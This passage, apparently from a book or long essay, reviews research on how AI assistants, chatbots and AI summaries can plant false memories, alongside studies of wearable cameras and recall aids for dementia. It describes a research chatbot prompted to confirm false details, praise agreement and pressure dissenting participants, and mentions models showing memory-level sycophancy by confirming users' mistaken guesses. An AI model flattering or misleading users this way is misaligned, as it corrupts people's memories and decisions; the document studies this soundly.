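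If the woman guesses, "I told you I rang them from the hospital car park, didn't I?", and the assistant says yes without any record of her saying so, it confirms her guess much as the interviewers did in the forced confabulation experiments.

### What users can check

ChatGPT users can now see and correct much of what the system has stored about them on a page called the memory summary. Another feature, Sources, can appear below a reply and list the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI released Sources with the GPT-5.5 Instant model and designed the memory summary to complement it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

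This helps more if the display links to the original chat, where the man would see "might" and "if work allows". A saved memory would show him only the faulty note. OpenAI also warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped a response, and that the summary leaves some details out. If the wedding is missing from Sources or the summary, the system may still have a record of it.

Correcting a mistake can also take several steps. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original source in place. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Someone who deletes old chats for privacy could therefore keep the note about the wedding and delete the only message that shows it is wrong.

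## What have experiments found when AI supplies the account?

When a user reads an error in an assistant's notes, its effect depends on her memory. In most research on misinformation, the false detail came from a question, a written account or another person. More recent experiments have used robots, chatbots and image-editing software to supply it.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. A social robot gave people some wrong words before a recognition test, and people wrongly remembered 77% of them. The robot had about as much influence as a person would, even though the words were neutral and not especially memorable. Psychologists call this social contagion, and it also happened in the experiment where a secret helper mentioned objects that were not in a household scene. The 77%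 overstates the robot's effect, because people in recognition tests also accept some wrong words that nobody has suggested to them.

### A chatbot that asked leading questions

Chan and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 people, 50 in each of four groups. Everyone watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group then took a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery, five of which had a false premise. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

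Some people answered these questions on an online form. Others typed their answers to a scripted chatbot, which only asked the questions, or to a generative chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and also commented on what they said. The researchers told everyone who used a chatbot that it was an AI police chatbot.

The memory test used a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". An answer on the yes side about any of the five false details counted as a false memory. All but six people took the test again about a week later.

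| How people were questioned | False memories straight away | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the possible false memories, not of people. The generative chatbot group averaged 1.82 false memories out of five, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes describes this as the share of users who were misled, but that share must have been at least as high and was probably much higher, since few people are likely to have accepted all five.

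Some people in the control group (first row) said yes to a false detail although nobody had misled them. Compared with that group, the generative chatbot raised the rate of false memories by about 26 percentage points on the day and 16 points a week later. The false memories of people who used the chatbot lasted the week, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but the control group's nearly doubled over the same week, which narrowed the gap. One possible reason is that the memory test asked about the false details, so the control group had also come across them by the second test.

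The scripted chatbot produced slightly more false memories than the online form, but the difference was not significant, so the chat window alone doesn't seem to have had much effect. The generative chatbot produced significantly more than either, probably because of the comments it added.

Those comments followed special instructions. The paper describes the chatbot as prompted to agree with participants, but it was also told to treat the false answers to the five misleading questions as correct, and to describe answers that contradicted its version of events as out of line with the evidence or with what most people had said. When someone accepted that there was a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot confirmed it, said the footage might show the vehicle, and called the person's attention to detail "commendable".

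Another participant wrote that they weren't sure any of the robbers had a tattoo, and in fact none did. The chatbot replied that this answer "does not coincide with the records we have", and added that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. In the memory test, the participant reported having seen a tattoo.

This is only one exchange, but something similar could happen if the woman told her assistant that she didn't remember a car park and it answered her correct doubt from a faulty note. An assistant could also confirm a mistake the user had just made, as this chatbot did, but without being instructed to. The tests of memory-level sycophancy found models doing this. Real assistants are much less likely to combine confirmation, praise, invented detail and pressure on people who disagree, so the 36.4% is better evidence of what a chatbot can do to memory than of what one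 usually does.

The paper also reports that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 against 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3). These averages probably exaggerate the difference in confidence. Any answer on the yes side scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 must count people with no false memories as zero. The chatbot probably left more people with at least one false memory, which would have raised its group's average even if nobody felt more confident.

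It is harder to draw conclusions about who was most susceptible. People who knew less about chatbots formed more false memories, but so did people who knew more about AI in general and people who were more interested in crime investigations. Chan and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of AI may not include knowing how chatbots go wrong. That is possible, but they tested about sixteen factors in 200 people, and the opposite results for two such similar factors could easily be due to chance.

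### Discussing an article or reading a summary of it

People usually reply to an assistant as well as read what it writes, so it matters whether a conversation damages memory more than a text does. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a second experiment from the same laboratory, compared the two. In it, 180 people read articles and then did nothing further, read an honest summary, read a misleading summary, discussed the material with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details.

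The articles covered a British shoplifting case, the funding of drug development and Thai politics after the 2023 election, according to an unsigned online account of the study. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the test had 15 questions, five of them about the false details.

The misleading summary led to more false memories than reading the articles alone, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the misleading chatbot led to significantly more than the summary. According to the unsigned account, people who used the misleading chatbot formed false memories at 2.92 times the rate of people who had only read the articles. Hedrih notes that the false details also left people with fewer correct memories.

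The chatbot may have done worse partly because it can repeat a false detail over several turns, while a summary can give it just once. People also have to think about a message to answer it, and they may put the false detail into their own words. If the woman replies to the message about the car park with "God, yes, and it was freezing," she has added to the detail, and the assistant may then mention the cold as well.

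In studies that use articles, it is hard to tell a false memory from a new belief. Someone might take a chatbot's false claim about the Thai election as extra information, without thinking that it was in the article. They would be wrong about the election, but they wouldn't be misremembering what they had read. An invented phone call is less ambiguous, because if the woman believes it happened, she is wrong about her own past.

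### One wrong detail in a summary

The two MIT experiments used systems set up to mislead. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, were interested in unintended errors, such as those in an automatic summary of police video. Their memory experiment closely follows the 1978 red Datsun experiment. People watched a 25-second animated clip in which a red car approached a junction, turned and hit a pedestrian. Half of the clips had a stop sign at the junction and half had a yield sign.

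Khusainov (2026), in the Russian-language *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events*, reports an experiment that 360 Americans started and 331 finished, with 328 remaining after attention checks. Participants watched a clip and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary that identified a sign in the clip either correctly or incorrectly. They then took a test with twelve two-choice questions, one of them about the sign.

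Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. The second group still generally remembered the clip. They averaged 91.4% on the other eleven questions, and 96.6% remembered that it was daytime, which the summary hadn't mentioned.

The researchers also told some people that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. This made no significant difference. Among people whose summary named the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who thought an AI had written it answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. How much people trusted AI or used chatbots didn't make a significant difference either.

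The 39-point gap is large, but the misleading summary may not account for all of it. Everyone read a summary that named a sign, so some of the 83.6% may have got the answer from the summary rather than the clip. Without a group that read nothing about the sign, it is impossible to tell how much the accurate summary raised accuracy and how much the misleading one lowered it.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection to the 1978 experiment also applies here. Suppose that of every 100 people, 28 remember the sign, 39 don't remember it and rely on the summary, and 33 guess. About 84 would answer correctly after an accurate summary, and about 45 after a misleading one. That matches the results without anyone's memory having changed. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes participants as having replaced one piece of the video with the written version. Some may have done so, but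 a test with the wrong sign as one of its two answers can't distinguish them from people who didn't remember the sign and trusted the summary.

This distinction might not matter much to the woman at first. If she has no memory of where she rang from, she would give the same answer whether she trusted the summary or came to remember the car park. It would matter later if she treated her answer as independent evidence that the assistant was right.

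The researchers also introduced the wrong sign themselves. They edited one of ChatGPT's better summaries so that the versions differed only where they wanted them to. This was the right choice for an experiment on memory, but the result doesn't show how often a model makes such a mistake, or whether its unplanned mistakes are as convincing.

Another experiment used a police report. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident, then gave them an AI-generated report on it 24 hours later. Spearing and colleagues told a conference in May 2026 that errors in the report distorted both what people remembered and how they perceived the incident. The participants had only read about the incident, so their memories probably had less of the visual detail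 that helps people tell what they saw from what they were told.

### What the models left out by themselves

Sim and colleagues looked separately at the mistakes models make when nobody edits the output. They had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, each summarise both clips five times. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

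All 20 summaries contained mistakes, between seven and 21 each, according to SmarterArticles. The researchers had listed 19 central details beforehand, and the summaries left out 51.6% of them on average. Nineteen of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. At least one error about a central detail appeared in 65% of the summaries, and 60% added something that was not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian never stepped into the road.

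Twenty summaries of two nearly identical clips are far too few to estimate an error rate. If a model couldn't make out the collision in this animation, it would fail on every attempt, and the 19 failures would be one or two failures repeated. Summarising video also differs from summarising what a user has typed, because typed text gives the model the user's exact words.

The study's memory experiment tested a swapped road sign, but the most common fault in the summaries was omission. The two halves of the study therefore don't show that people forget collisions when a model leaves them out. Someone who watched a car hit a pedestrian the day before would probably notice if a 300-word summary didn't mention it. Leaving out an event is also a weaker suggestion than denying it. In the earlier research on a filmed kidnapping, people dropped details from their accounts only after repeated suggestions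 that those details had not happened.

The omissions do resemble those in tests of assistant memory, where missing facts were the most common problem. A reader who knows only that a summary can contain mistakes will probably look for false statements. Missing facts are harder to look for, especially years later, when the reader may no longer know what should be there.

### Edited pictures

An assistant with access to a user's photo library can show them pictures, which software may have altered. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people 24 images for two minutes, including politicians, holiday views and a wedding. After a short game of Pac-Man, participants saw more images, which they believed were filtered versions of the first set. Depending on their group, this second set contained the original images, AI-edited ones, five-second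 AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited images.

Only 12 of the 24 images had edited versions. The edits included changing a woman's expression, turning day into night and adding a military vehicle. Participants then answered a question about each original image, such as whether the bride had been smiling, while looking at a copy with the relevant part covered. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The table gives the average results for those 12 images.

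| What people saw the second time | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.27 | 7.94 |
| Videos of original images | 2.84 | 6.98 |
| Edited images | 3.77 | 6.47 |
| Videos of edited images | 4.64 | 5.26 |

The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The edited images produced 1.67 times as many false memories as the originals, and the videos of edited images produced 2.05 times as many. People's confidence in their false memories was also 1.19 times as high after the videos of edited images. Changes to people led to the most errors, up to 45.3% of answers in the group that saw videos of edited images. Changes to surroundings produced the largest relative increase, to 2.2 times the control rate.

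The comparison favors the control group, who saw the original images twice and so had an extra chance to learn them. People who saw videos of the original images are a somewhat fairer comparison, because their second set had much the same content, though in motion. They made slightly more mistakes than the control group. People who saw videos of edited images gave nearly two more wrong answers out of 12 than those who saw videos of the originals, so the fairer comparison still shows some harm from the edits.

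Every group saw a label describing the second set as AI-enhanced, so participants had some warning that the pictures might not match the originals, but many still answered from the altered version. There was no unlabelled group, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped. People may also have taken "enhanced" to mean better colours or sharper focus, and not expected a different expression on someone's face.

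The holiday views in the experiment were somebody else's. A person's own photographs could have more influence, as the class photograph in the slime experiment suggests, or less, because the person was there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that some phones now edit pictures as people take them. Google's Best Take, for instance, combines the best parts of several shots. A family could end up with a photograph of everyone smiling at once when they never quite did, and have no original to compare it with.

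Pataranutaporn and colleagues also suspect that people who knowingly edit their own pictures may later forget having done so, but left this to future research. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) examines photo editing with generative AI as a way of remembering. A person who edits a photo knows about the change at the time, whereas the woman had no part in adding a car park to her assistant's notes, unless she once guessed at one.

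### Forgetting which part came from the AI

In these experiments, the AI introduced a mistake into an event that participants had supplied. An assistant's account of someone's past is more mixed, because much of it began as something the user typed. *The AI Memory Gap*, discussed earlier, tested memory for such mixed work. People came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, and later identified which had involved AI. They named the source of their ideas correctly 65.8% of the time. They did worse when one part came from them and the other from the AI, for example when the idea was their own but the chatbot had helped write it up.

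The woman's note was also joint work, since she said "relieved, I suppose" and the assistant made it firm. If people lose track of who contributed what to an idea, she may well lose track of how much of the relief was hers. But the study asked about ideas, which people invent, and she is remembering a real event. Its sights, sounds and place could help her tell what she lived through from what she and the assistant wrote, though after three years she may not remember many of them.

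In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed participants a short robbery video and had them write a statement about it with help from GPT, which was not set up to mislead them. Some used GPT in its default form, and others used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. Among those with the default version, people who believed they had understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust what GPT produced, according to the project's page, Studio for Narrative Spaces' *GenAI Shapes Eyewitness Recall*.

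This result may seem surprising, because someone with a clear memory needs less help and is better placed to notice mistakes. Perhaps GPT's text mostly matched what these people already thought, so they saw no reason to question it. Confident people can also be wrong, and those who are may find a fluent statement that agrees with them especially convincing. A correlation can't show which explanation is correct, but it gives some reason to doubt that users will consult an assistant only when they need to and otherwise trust themselves.

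### From a robbery video to a phone call

These experiments used a robbery, an animated crash, a police incident, some articles and a set of pictures, none of which came from the participants' own lives. Participants in the robbery experiment had no personal reason to care, a week later, whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. None of the experiments gave people an assistant with notes about their own lives and then had it get something wrong.

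The robbery results probably overstate the danger for important facts about a person's life. In the choice blindness experiments, people noticed most of the changes to their reports of rule-breaking. An assistant that told the woman she had taken the job in Leeds would not convince her. Her feelings after the phone call are more like the symptom ratings, where most people accepted the changes, so the robbery results may be roughly accurate for those feelings.

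The woman may, however, be more susceptible to false details than the participants in the AI experiments, because more time has passed. They encountered the false details between a few minutes and two days after the event, when their memories were still fairly fresh, while she is asking after three years. In the 1978 experiments, misleading information was more damaging after a delay.

Another difference is how often people encounter errors. The researchers made sure that everyone in the misleading conditions did, but the woman's assistant may be right about her forty times before it is wrong once. She is then less likely to encounter an error on any given day, but the correct answers also give her reason to believe the next one. The experiments were too short to build this kind of trust, although the offloading research found that people relied more on saved files once they had learned through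 practice that saving worked.

It is also unclear whether a personal assistant carries more or less authority than a police chatbot. A police chatbot sounds official, but people know it wasn't at the robbery. An assistant that answers "you told me you rang from the hospital" claims to repeat the user's own words. In Cochran's experiment, presenting altered answers as people's own did not make them more persuasive, but participants had given their original answers less than an hour earlier.

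The AI experiments have mostly counted yes-or-no answers, which don't separate remembering something from only believing it, a distinction that matters for autobiographical memory. A participant who said yes to the tattoo may have pictured it, or may only have believed a police chatbot that mentioned records. The researchers asked how sure people were, but not whether they could picture the tattoo or thought they had only read about it. Researchers in the shopping mall studies at least tried to separate recollection from belief, using interviews and arguing at length about the coding. The AI experiments therefore don't show whether the woman would come to remember standing in the car park or would just accept that she had.

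Researchers chose robberies and road signs because they can replay the film to see who is right, which they can't do with a phone call from three years ago. If the woman and her assistant disagree about the call, someone studying them would need the phone bill, and even that wouldn't show whether she felt relieved.

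## Where has machine-supported recall helped people?

Participants in the experiments on misleading AI would have remembered more accurately without it. But they had ordinary memories and were recalling recent events. Someone with amnesia or dementia may remember nothing of an event after a week, so the case for using a machine is much stronger for them.

### A camera that takes its own pictures

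Much of the evidence comes from SenseCam, a small wearable camera that Microsoft Research developed in Cambridge. It hung round the neck and took a picture about every 30 seconds, and also whenever its sensors detected a change, such as in light or temperature. The wearer could later play back hundreds of pictures on a computer, like a flip-book of the day.

Hodges and colleagues (2006) tested a wearable camera with "Mrs B", a 63-year-old woman with amnesia after an inflammation of the brain. She usually remembered nothing about a significant event a week later. She wore the camera to nine events. The day after each one, her husband asked what she remembered, then went through the pictures with her. They repeated this every two days for at least two weeks. He later scored her answers against his own list of key points, and her recall had nearly tripled over that period. They then went one,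 two and three months without looking at the pictures or discussing the events, reviewing the pictures again before each of the two longer gaps. At the final test she recalled 76% of the key points on average, although some of the events had happened 11 months earlier.

Her husband also kept a detailed diary of three other events. Going over it kept her memory of them fairly steady, but after a month without it she remembered nothing about them.

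Her husband chose the key points and marked the answers himself, so he could have been generous without meaning to be. The scoring also counted only what she got right, so her score would have been the same if she had added something that never happened.

Woodberry, Browne and colleagues (2018), in *The use of a wearable camera improves autobiographical memory*, used much the same method with six people who had mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Over two weeks of reviews, recall improved in five of the six with the camera and in only one with written notes. One person then dropped out. After three months, four of the remaining five remembered more of the events they had reviewed in pictures than of those they had reviewed in notes, and average recall was more than three times as high for the pictured events. Browne, Berry and colleagues, in *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and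 quality of life*, had found a smaller advantage in a single patient, who after six months recalled twice as many details with the camera as with a diary.

The camera may have done better partly because people liked it more. All six of Woodberry's patients disliked the written notes. One said, "I don't like being reminded of things I cannot remember." The researchers asked for equal time on both kinds of review but couldn't ensure equal attention.

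A more recent phone app, HippoCamera, requires more effort from its users. They describe an event aloud for eight seconds and film it for 24, and the app later replays the description over a sped-up version of the film. Chang, Hong and Barense (2026), in *Improving autobiographical episodic memory, quality of life, and sense of self*, report that in earlier research older adults recalled over 50% more detail about events they had replayed than about events they had only recorded. The gain lasted at least three months after they stopped using the app. This is a better comparison than one with a diary, because people had filmed both sets of events.

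Chang and colleagues then tried the app for 11 weeks with G.F., a 79-year-old man with early dementia. He too recalled the replayed events in more detail, and he reported a better quality of life and fewer symptoms of depression. The study had no comparison for those last two results, however, and regular video calls with a researcher during the pandemic could have lifted his mood.

### Remembering the event or knowing about it

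Mrs B seems to have remembered the events themselves, not only the pictures of them. A patient who looks at the same pictures every two days could learn their contents as facts, but Mrs B recalled that someone had been rude to her and that some food hadn't tasted nice, neither of which was in the pictures. Her husband was also quick to point out when she was only repeating facts she had learned.

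Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007), in *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, tested this distinction with 19 healthy students, who wore the camera for two days. The students later listed the events of those days and of two days without the camera. For each event, they said whether they could re-experience it ("remember") or had worked out that it must have happened ("know"), which is close to the earlier distinction between recollection and belief. They then looked at ten pictures, either their own or another student's, and added anything else that came to mind.

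Students remembered more events when they saw their own pictures. *A critical review of the effects of wearable cameras on memory*, by Silva, Pinho and colleagues, puts the gain at about two events. Sellen and colleagues suspect that pictures become less able to revive recollection as people forget, though the decline was not quite significant. Over four months, the students' ability to work out what must have happened stayed about the same with their own pictures but declined with someone else's. Only ten students took the four-month test, and the researchers couldn't check whether the events the students listed had really happened.

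If the same holds over longer periods, old records will mostly tell people what happened without helping them remember it. This can still be useful. A photograph of the hospital car park from that spring would show the woman that she had been there, even if she didn't remember it. A sentence from her assistant might convince her just as well, but it would be weaker evidence, because software can write the sentence without any record of the car park.

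Silva and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of wearable cameras and found that few had tested recollection. Eleven were case studies, and many of the rest had fewer than 20 participants. They describe a healthy man who wore a SenseCam every day for two and a half years. When researchers showed him pictures of 50 randomly chosen events, he said he recollected 14% of the events.

Accurate pictures can also produce errors. One patient in the review learned from his own pictures that he had visited a place on campus with prominent columns, then came to believe he had visited other places with columns. In a study of a museum tour, reviewing pictures made healthy people more likely to falsely recognise similar pictures of things they had not seen. Reviewing only some things can also make people forget others. In *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018) took people on a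 campus tour and later had them practise recalling some of the objects they had seen. Participants remembered those objects better but forgot more of the other objects from the same places.

### Assistants that answer questions

People who use a camera as a memory aid have to search the pictures themselves, but newer aids use AI to answer questions. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes two from the MIT Media Lab. Memoro listens through a wearable audio device and gives short answers on request or when it infers that the wearer has forgotten something. It made people more confident in their recall without making their conversations worse, but that doesn't show their recall was more accurate. MemPal uses cameras and spoken questions to help older adults find things at home. Its mistakes are easy to catch, because someone told that their keys are on the kitchen shelf can go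 and look.

REMORA, which runs on an ordinary phone or browser, is for questions that are harder to check, such as what a doctor said. It records conversations with consent, transcribes them and identifies who is speaking. A language model then picks out things the user may need later, such as appointments, instructions and names. REMORA saves a summary of each item with the original words and a link to the conversation. If the man with the sister in York had said "I might go to the wedding" while REMORA was recording, the transcript would include the word "might" even if the summary left it out.

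When the user asks a question, REMORA searches these records by exact words, meaning, people and time. It needs all four because a question like "What did she say yesterday?" contains almost nothing about the topic. A language model then has to answer only from the records it receives, and the reply shows which conversation they came from. If the records don't contain the answer, the model is instructed to say that the memory is not available.

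Refusing to answer is the hardest part to get right, because a search returns its best matches even when none of them is relevant. The paper's outline of the system includes a minimum score to block weak matches, but the version the researchers built has no cut-off and relies on the language model to detect when the records don't answer the question. Jawaid and colleagues say the cut-off is the first change they would make.

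Ten people who said they had memory problems tried REMORA in scripted conversations. Direct questions usually brought up the right record. The researchers have written 250 test questions, 70 of them about things nobody said, but have not yet reported how often REMORA answers accurately or refuses when it should. The design is sensible, but there is not much evidence for it yet.

An answer that matches the record can still be wrong if the record is wrong. In tests, the transcription software got 5.7% of words wrong on clear recorded speech and 10.6% with heavy background noise. Most errors were wrong words and very few were gaps, so a bad transcript can still read smoothly. If the software transcribes a dose of "fifteen" as "fifty", REMORA may report the wrong dose and link to the transcript that contains it.

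### A chatbot that only asks

A machine can also help people remember without telling them anything about the event. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered questions from an interviewer, a third typed answers to the scripted chatbot ChatCharlie, and the rest gave no account. A week later, everyone had the same detailed interview in person, and the researchers scored the interviews against a list of 111 details from the film.

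| First account | Correct details | Errors | Accuracy | Share of the 111 details recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 6.6 | 89% | 51% |
| To an interviewer | 52.5 | 4.4 | 90% | 47% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 85% | 34% |

People who had given an early account to either the chatbot or the interviewer remembered far more than the third group, who had not, and were slightly more accurate. The chatbot and interviewer groups did not differ significantly in overall recall, so most of the benefit probably came from recalling the film while it was fresh. It is less clear whether early questioning affected how often people invented details. Dando and Adam write that both questioned groups invented fewer than the third group, but their table gives the third group the lowest figure. Every group averaged fewer than two invented details per person.

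ChatCharlie's questions followed police guidance for taking first accounts. Some were closed questions and others were open invitations to describe what happened, and the participants had to supply the details themselves. This gave them practice at retrieving their own memories, without suggested details that they could later confuse with those memories. By contrast, the scripted chatbot in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment asked leading questions and increased false memories. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different films and tests and Dando and Adam had no group with leading questions, but it suggests that the wording of the questions matters more than whether a chatbot asks them.

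Three years ago, the woman's assistant could have asked "What happened with Leeds?" and saved her reply word for word. Answering would have given her some practice at remembering the day, and the record would contain only what she chose to say. But the offloading experiments suggest that she might have made less effort to remember if she expected to look up her reply later. Dando and Adam tested people's memory without the record, so their study can't show how large that effect would be.

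### What people get wrong without help

Comparing these tools with a perfect memory would be unfair, because ordinary memory is incomplete and sometimes wrong. After one week, the healthy adults in the third group, whose average age was about 30, recalled about a third of a one-minute film, and about 15% of what they reported was wrong. Everyday mistakes can be more serious. *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training with Older Adults* gives the example of an older person who remembers taking a tablet today but took it yesterday.

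*Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* points out that entries in a handwritten diary are only as accurate as the patient's memory, so reviewing them can strengthen a false memory. An assistant's notes have the same weakness when they are based on what a user typed after the event.

Whether people make more mistakes with the tool or without it depends partly on how one counts them. Of the 111 details, the third group got about 38 right and 6 wrong, and didn't mention the other 67. Suppose an assistant filled in those 67 and was right nine times out of ten. The account would then have about 98 correct details and 13 false ones. It would be far more complete, and a slightly higher share of its details would be correct, but it would contain about twice as many false ones.

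Whether that is a good trade depends on what the person wants the account for. Someone trying to reconstruct a week's spending would probably accept it. The woman might not, because one false detail, that she had felt relieved, could affect her decision about the job. Without the assistant, she would at least know that she couldn't remember how she had felt.

None of these studies directly measured the trade-off between correct and false memories. The tests with Mrs B and Woodberry's patients counted correct details but not false ones, and in the experiments on misleading AI, researchers mostly planted the errors on purpose.

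### Who gains most

Healthy people seem to gain only a little from reviewing pictures, and they can often tell when a record is wrong about something important. People with ordinary forgetfulness may gain more from a tool like REMORA, particularly for instructions and appointments, which they can check with the clinic if an answer looks odd.

Dementia is the hardest case. Without a record, even an imperfect one, these patients may not remember an event at all, and the improvements in Woodberry's study were large. But false memories also become more common with dementia, and a link to a transcript does little for someone who can't follow it or won't remember checking it. On some days before the trial, G.F. did not recognise his wife or son. Some of Woodberry's patients later forgot taking part in the research and were surprised that their memory had improved.

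In the successful trials, another person often checked what the patient recalled. Mrs B's husband had been at many of the events or knew about them, and he noticed when she was reciting. Two of Woodberry's six patients had no spouse, and a researcher accompanied at least some of the patients to the events instead. Few people living alone with dementia will have anyone who can do that.

Suppose the woman's father now has dementia and asks an assistant whether she came to see him on Sunday. A dated photograph of the two of them might help him remember the visit, or at least show him that it happened. But if the assistant has only a note that she was planning to come, it could tell him she came even though she was ill at home. If it finds no note, it could tell him she didn't come even though she did, and he might spend the evening thinking she had forgotten him. She could correct either mistake,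 but only if he mentioned it to her.

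## Can an assistant change a life story without saying anything false?

Suppose the woman asks her assistant in December what her year was like. It replies that a client threatened to leave in March, that a colleague quit in June and left her with his projects, and that an audit went badly in October. All of this is true, but the reply leaves out that the client stayed, that her manager praised how she handled the extra projects, and that she spent two weeks in Portugal with her sister. She may come to remember a worse year than she had, even though the reply contains no errors for her to notice.

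### Forgetting what nobody mentions

Recalling one thing can make related things harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. In the original 1994 design, people study pairs such as "fruit–apple", "fruit–orange" and "vegetable–broccoli". They then practise half of the items from half of the categories, for example by completing "fruit–ap". Afterwards they remember apple best, but they remember orange less well than broccoli, although they practised neither. The most widely accepted explanation is that people suppress orange while they search for apple.

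Cuc, Hirst and Koppel (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, found that this also happens to people who only listen. Two people studied the same material, one recalled part of it aloud while the other listened, and both later took a memory test. The first experiment used word pairs, the second used stories, and the third let people talk freely. In all three, listeners forgot related things that the speaker had left out. Zhu and Zhang (2021), in *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?*, give the effect size for the first experiment as f = 0.5, which is large by the conventional threshold of 0.4. But that figure compares all the types of item, so it reflects the benefit of hearing some items again as well as the forgetting of others.

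Listeners seem to forget what a speaker leaves out only when they silently search their own memory along with the speaker. Cuc and colleagues found this forgetting in listeners who were checking the speaker's accuracy, but not in those judging how smoothly the speaker remembered. Comparing an assistant's account with one's own memory is the best way to catch a false detail, but it may also make the events the account leaves out harder to recall.

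*Forgetting Our Personal Past* (Stone, Barnier and colleagues, 2012) tested this with people's memories of their own lives. In the first experiment, strangers each described 30 memories in response to cues such as "happy", "tragedy" and "hardworking". On another day they worked in pairs, and both members of a pair studied one person's memories. One member, the speaker, then recalled some of these aloud three times, while the other, the listener, rated how relevant each was to their own identity. After ten minutes of Sudoku, each person had a minute per cue to recall as many of the memories as they could. A second experiment used couples and mostly shared experiences. The table shows how much the listeners recalled.

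| Listeners | Memories the speaker recalled | Unmentioned memories from the same cues | Memories from other cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, own memories | 80% | 44% | 67% |
| Strangers, someone else's memories | 68% | 25% | 54% |
| Couples | 76% | 36% | 62% |

The forgetting was about as strong for happy memories as for unhappy or neutral ones.

The first row gives a rough idea of how the summary could affect her memory. Suppose the woman's year at work contained ten crises and ten successes, and she would normally recall about seven of each. If the assistant brings up all the crises and she responds like these listeners, she will recall eight crises and about four successes, so crises will make up two-thirds of what she remembers about work instead of half. Her memory of Portugal should be unaffected if she thinks of it as a holiday. But if she has asked about "my year", the holiday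 and the crises belong to the same category, and she may become less likely to recall the holiday too.

This is probably an upper estimate. Participants heard each memory three times and took the test soon afterwards. They may also have started with the memories they had just heard and run out of time for the rest. A success she fails to list within a minute may come back as soon as someone mentions the client's name.

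It is also unclear whether a written message has this effect. Zhu and Zhang found equal forgetting whether the speaker was in the room or on video, looking the listener in the eye in both cases. They cite earlier work that found the effect with text and audio, but also a recent study that found none with a recorded voice. Trust might matter as well, although Stone and colleagues found forgetting in couples too. They had thought that people might not bother to search their own memory when a trusted partner was speaking, which would have protected them from forgetting.

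The memories most at risk may be those that normally come to mind easily. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, found this forgetting only for common examples of a category, probably because these compete more strongly with what the speaker is recalling. Selective reminders sometimes help, though. Abel and Baeuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, point to research on individuals in which recalling some things improved memory for others. A mention of the difficult client might bring back all of March, including the day the client decided to stay.

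The effects are largest in studies of free conversation. In the third experiment by Stone and colleagues, strangers talked for about five minutes and later recalled 22% of the unmentioned related memories and 57% of the unrelated ones. Hung, Ng and Huang (2018) pooled studies of this kind in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Contexts* and also found large effects. But people in a conversation choose what to talk about, and they probably leave out memories they already find hard to recall. So the experiments in which researchers chose what the speaker recalled are better evidence, though less like real life.

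### From events to a story about oneself

Forgetting a few successes matters more if it changes how the woman sees herself. The psychologist Dan McAdams argues that people understand who they are through a life story, which they build by choosing and connecting events. He calls this narrative identity. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) gives examples from her own life, such as leaving a secure job in law for philosophy and trying to be a better sister. Stories like these also guide what people do next. If the woman thinks of her job as one crisis after another, the offer in another city will look more attractive.

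Stone and colleagues describe how selective recall could shape a life story. Phil and his girlfriend once got lost on a mountain. When he tells the story, he leaves out how tense they were with each other, and in time neither of them easily remembers the tension. They may then describe themselves as good travelling companions. Nothing Phil said was false, and the couple may be happier this way, though they might misjudge how well they would get along on a longer trip.

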